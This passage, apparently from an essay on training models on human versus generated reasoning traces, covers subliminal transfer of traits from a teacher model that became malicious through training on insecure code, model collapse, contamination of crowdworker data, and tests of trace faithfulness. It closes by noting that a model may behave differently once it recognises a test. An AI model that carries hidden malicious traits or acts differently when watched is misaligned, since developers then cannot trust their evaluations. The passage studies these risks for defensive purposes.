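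Reasoning traces can carry traits in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that had become malicious through training on insecure code, and had it write solutions to GSM8K problems. They kept only solutions that reached the right answer and didn't look malicious. Students trained on these solutions still gave some malicious answers to unrelated questions.

A simplified calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose that the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and that learning to love owls has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any text, the teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ, where J describes how each output depends on each weight. One small training step towards those outputs changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the student's change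 and the teacher's is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so this step never moves the student in the opposite direction from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about.

The argument applies only if the two models start from the same or nearly the same weights. In the experiments, traits mostly did not pass between unrelated models. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by choosing a teacher from another family, but a student may learn more easily from the traces of a closely related model. Human traces avoid the problem, but it could return if a related model paraphrases them first.

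Nobody can find such a trait by reading the traces. A developer could instead plant a harmless one, such as a preference for owls, in a copy of the teacher, then train one student on that copy's traces and another on the original teacher's. If only the first student picks up the preference, the traces can also carry traits that nobody planted. If neither does, that is only weak reassurance, because some traits may pass on more easily than others.

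### Habits that disappear

Variety can shrink when models learn from other models' text. Suppose one solver in 100 starts the Game of 24 by listing the ways to make a 6, and a model that has learned the proportions perfectly writes 100 new traces. The chance that none of them contains this habit is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the next model can't learn the habit from those traces alone.

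Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this process model collapse. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on its output, and repeated this several times. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in each generation's training data.

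Keeping all the old data works better still. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of training a simple statistical model over n generations. If each generation's data replace the last, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first. If the new data are added to everything that came before, it is multiplied by only

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

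which never exceeds 1.65. Collapse is therefore avoidable for developers who keep their human data.

Process imitation is at greater risk than this suggests. The average error can stay low while a rare habit of thought disappears. Developers also usually keep only the traces that reach right answers, which removes characteristic human mistakes faster than chance does. Most importantly, developers need a supply of human traces to begin with if they are to retain them in the training data.

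Counting first moves is an easy way to notice the loss. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of traces that begin with each move, the effective number of first moves is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

If people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among four moves, the effective number of moves is 3.3. If a model splits 80% and 20% between two, it is about 1.5. A developer should calculate this number after every round of training, because a model can keep getting more accurate while its moves become less varied.

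### Human traces that people did not write

Some traces that developers buy as human may come from a model. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise medical abstracts, though they studied only 44 workers. In a later experiment on Prolific, they estimated the share at about 30%. Asking people not to use models and making it hard to copy text cut that share by roughly half. In a separate survey, about a third of participants on Prolific admitted using a language model to answer open-ended questions.

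These figures are probably out of date, since models have become much better and far more people use them. They also come from short, poorly paid tasks, and nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for the experts who write for AI companies. Those experts have more reputation at stake, but they also spend hours on difficult writing that a model could do in a minute.

Contamination does more harm to tests than to training. If a third of the supposedly human participants in a comparison group are really models, a model can look human by resembling other models, and the developer would be most confident in results that were worthless as evidence.

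One way to estimate the damage is to measure how predictable the traces are. In Chandra and colleagues' experiments, a small model had a starting loss of 0.86 per token on human solutions and about 0.57 on generated ones. If a share c of a purchased batch is generated, its average loss should be about

(1 − c) × 0.86 + c × 0.57

An average of 0.77 would suggest that c is about 0.31. The estimate requires a reference sample from people who worked under supervision on similar problems. An honest writer with a plain style could look suspicious, so the method is better for judging a supplier than for accusing a person.

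A keystroke log with pauses and deletions is stronger evidence than a finished page because it is harder to fake, although someone can still retype a model's answer. Speech is safer if the speaker can't see another screen. The speaker could still have asked a model about the problem beforehand, so the developer should use new problems.

### Four tests, in order

A developer who wants to claim that a model reasons like people should first document where its reasoning traces came from, because a mistake there can invalidate every later result. The records should show who or what wrote each trace, how the developer knows, and whether a model edited it. For generated traces, they should also name the teacher model and the model it was built from. Good records can rule out known sources of contamination and hidden traits, but they provide no evidence about how the trained model reasons.

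The next test compares the model with people whose traces it has never seen, on problems it has never seen. Overall accuracy is not enough. People who thought aloud solved 49% of puzzles in the Game of 24. A model with the same score and unrelated mistakes would still agree with a typical person on about half the puzzles, since 0.49² + 0.51² is 0.50. A useful score removes this chance agreement:

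κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the model and a person both succeed or both fail on 80% of the puzzles, κ is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.6. The developer should then calculate κ for pairs of people, because a model can't reasonably be expected to match a person better than another person does. The same approach works for the order of steps, such as which operation comes first or whether the solver looks over all the numbers before starting.

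A model that passed would have human-like habits and mistakes on this kind of problem, but it might not use the written steps to reach its answers. For example, it could fail to divide because it had learned that people fail on division puzzles, then write a trace that fits the failure.

Changing a step in a reasoning trace can show whether the model's answer depends on it. The new step should be as good as the original, because a model that follows its trace might still correct a wrong step and reach the same answer. For example, when asked to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8, the solver aims for 6 × 4 in its trace and ends with (7 − 8/8) × 4. A developer could change the subgoal to 56 − 32 and let the model continue. If it now answers 7 × 8 − 8 × 4, the subgoal evidently influenced it. If it still gives the original answer, it probably wasn't using that step. People should take the same test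 with someone else's half-finished notes, since they may sometimes ignore a suggested subgoal too.

Passing this test would show only that the model uses the steps the developer altered, on problems of that difficulty. The trace could still omit something that mattered, and the computation between the steps could still differ from a person's.

The last test comes closest to what Conjecture promised. One group reads some of the model's traces and then predicts what the model will do on new problems, including which mistakes it will make. A second group makes predictions without the traces, and a third predicts what a person would do. If the first group does no better than the second, the traces don't help people predict the model. If the third group's predictions fit the model as well as they fit people, experience with people does carry over to predicting the model. The new problems should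 include unusual ones, such as the maze model's empty grid.

Developers can also change a detail of a request and ask readers whether the model's action will change. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of model behaviour with experiments of this kind. It found cases in which a model's reasoning stated no false cause, but nobody could have predicted the action from that reasoning.

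Even if readers correctly predict what a model does on each of 300 new problems, its true rate of surprises could still be 1%, since a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of producing no surprises in the test. That rate would cause little trouble in one person, but software making a million decisions a day would do something unexpected 10,000 times a day. The result would also apply only to problems like those in the test, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it.
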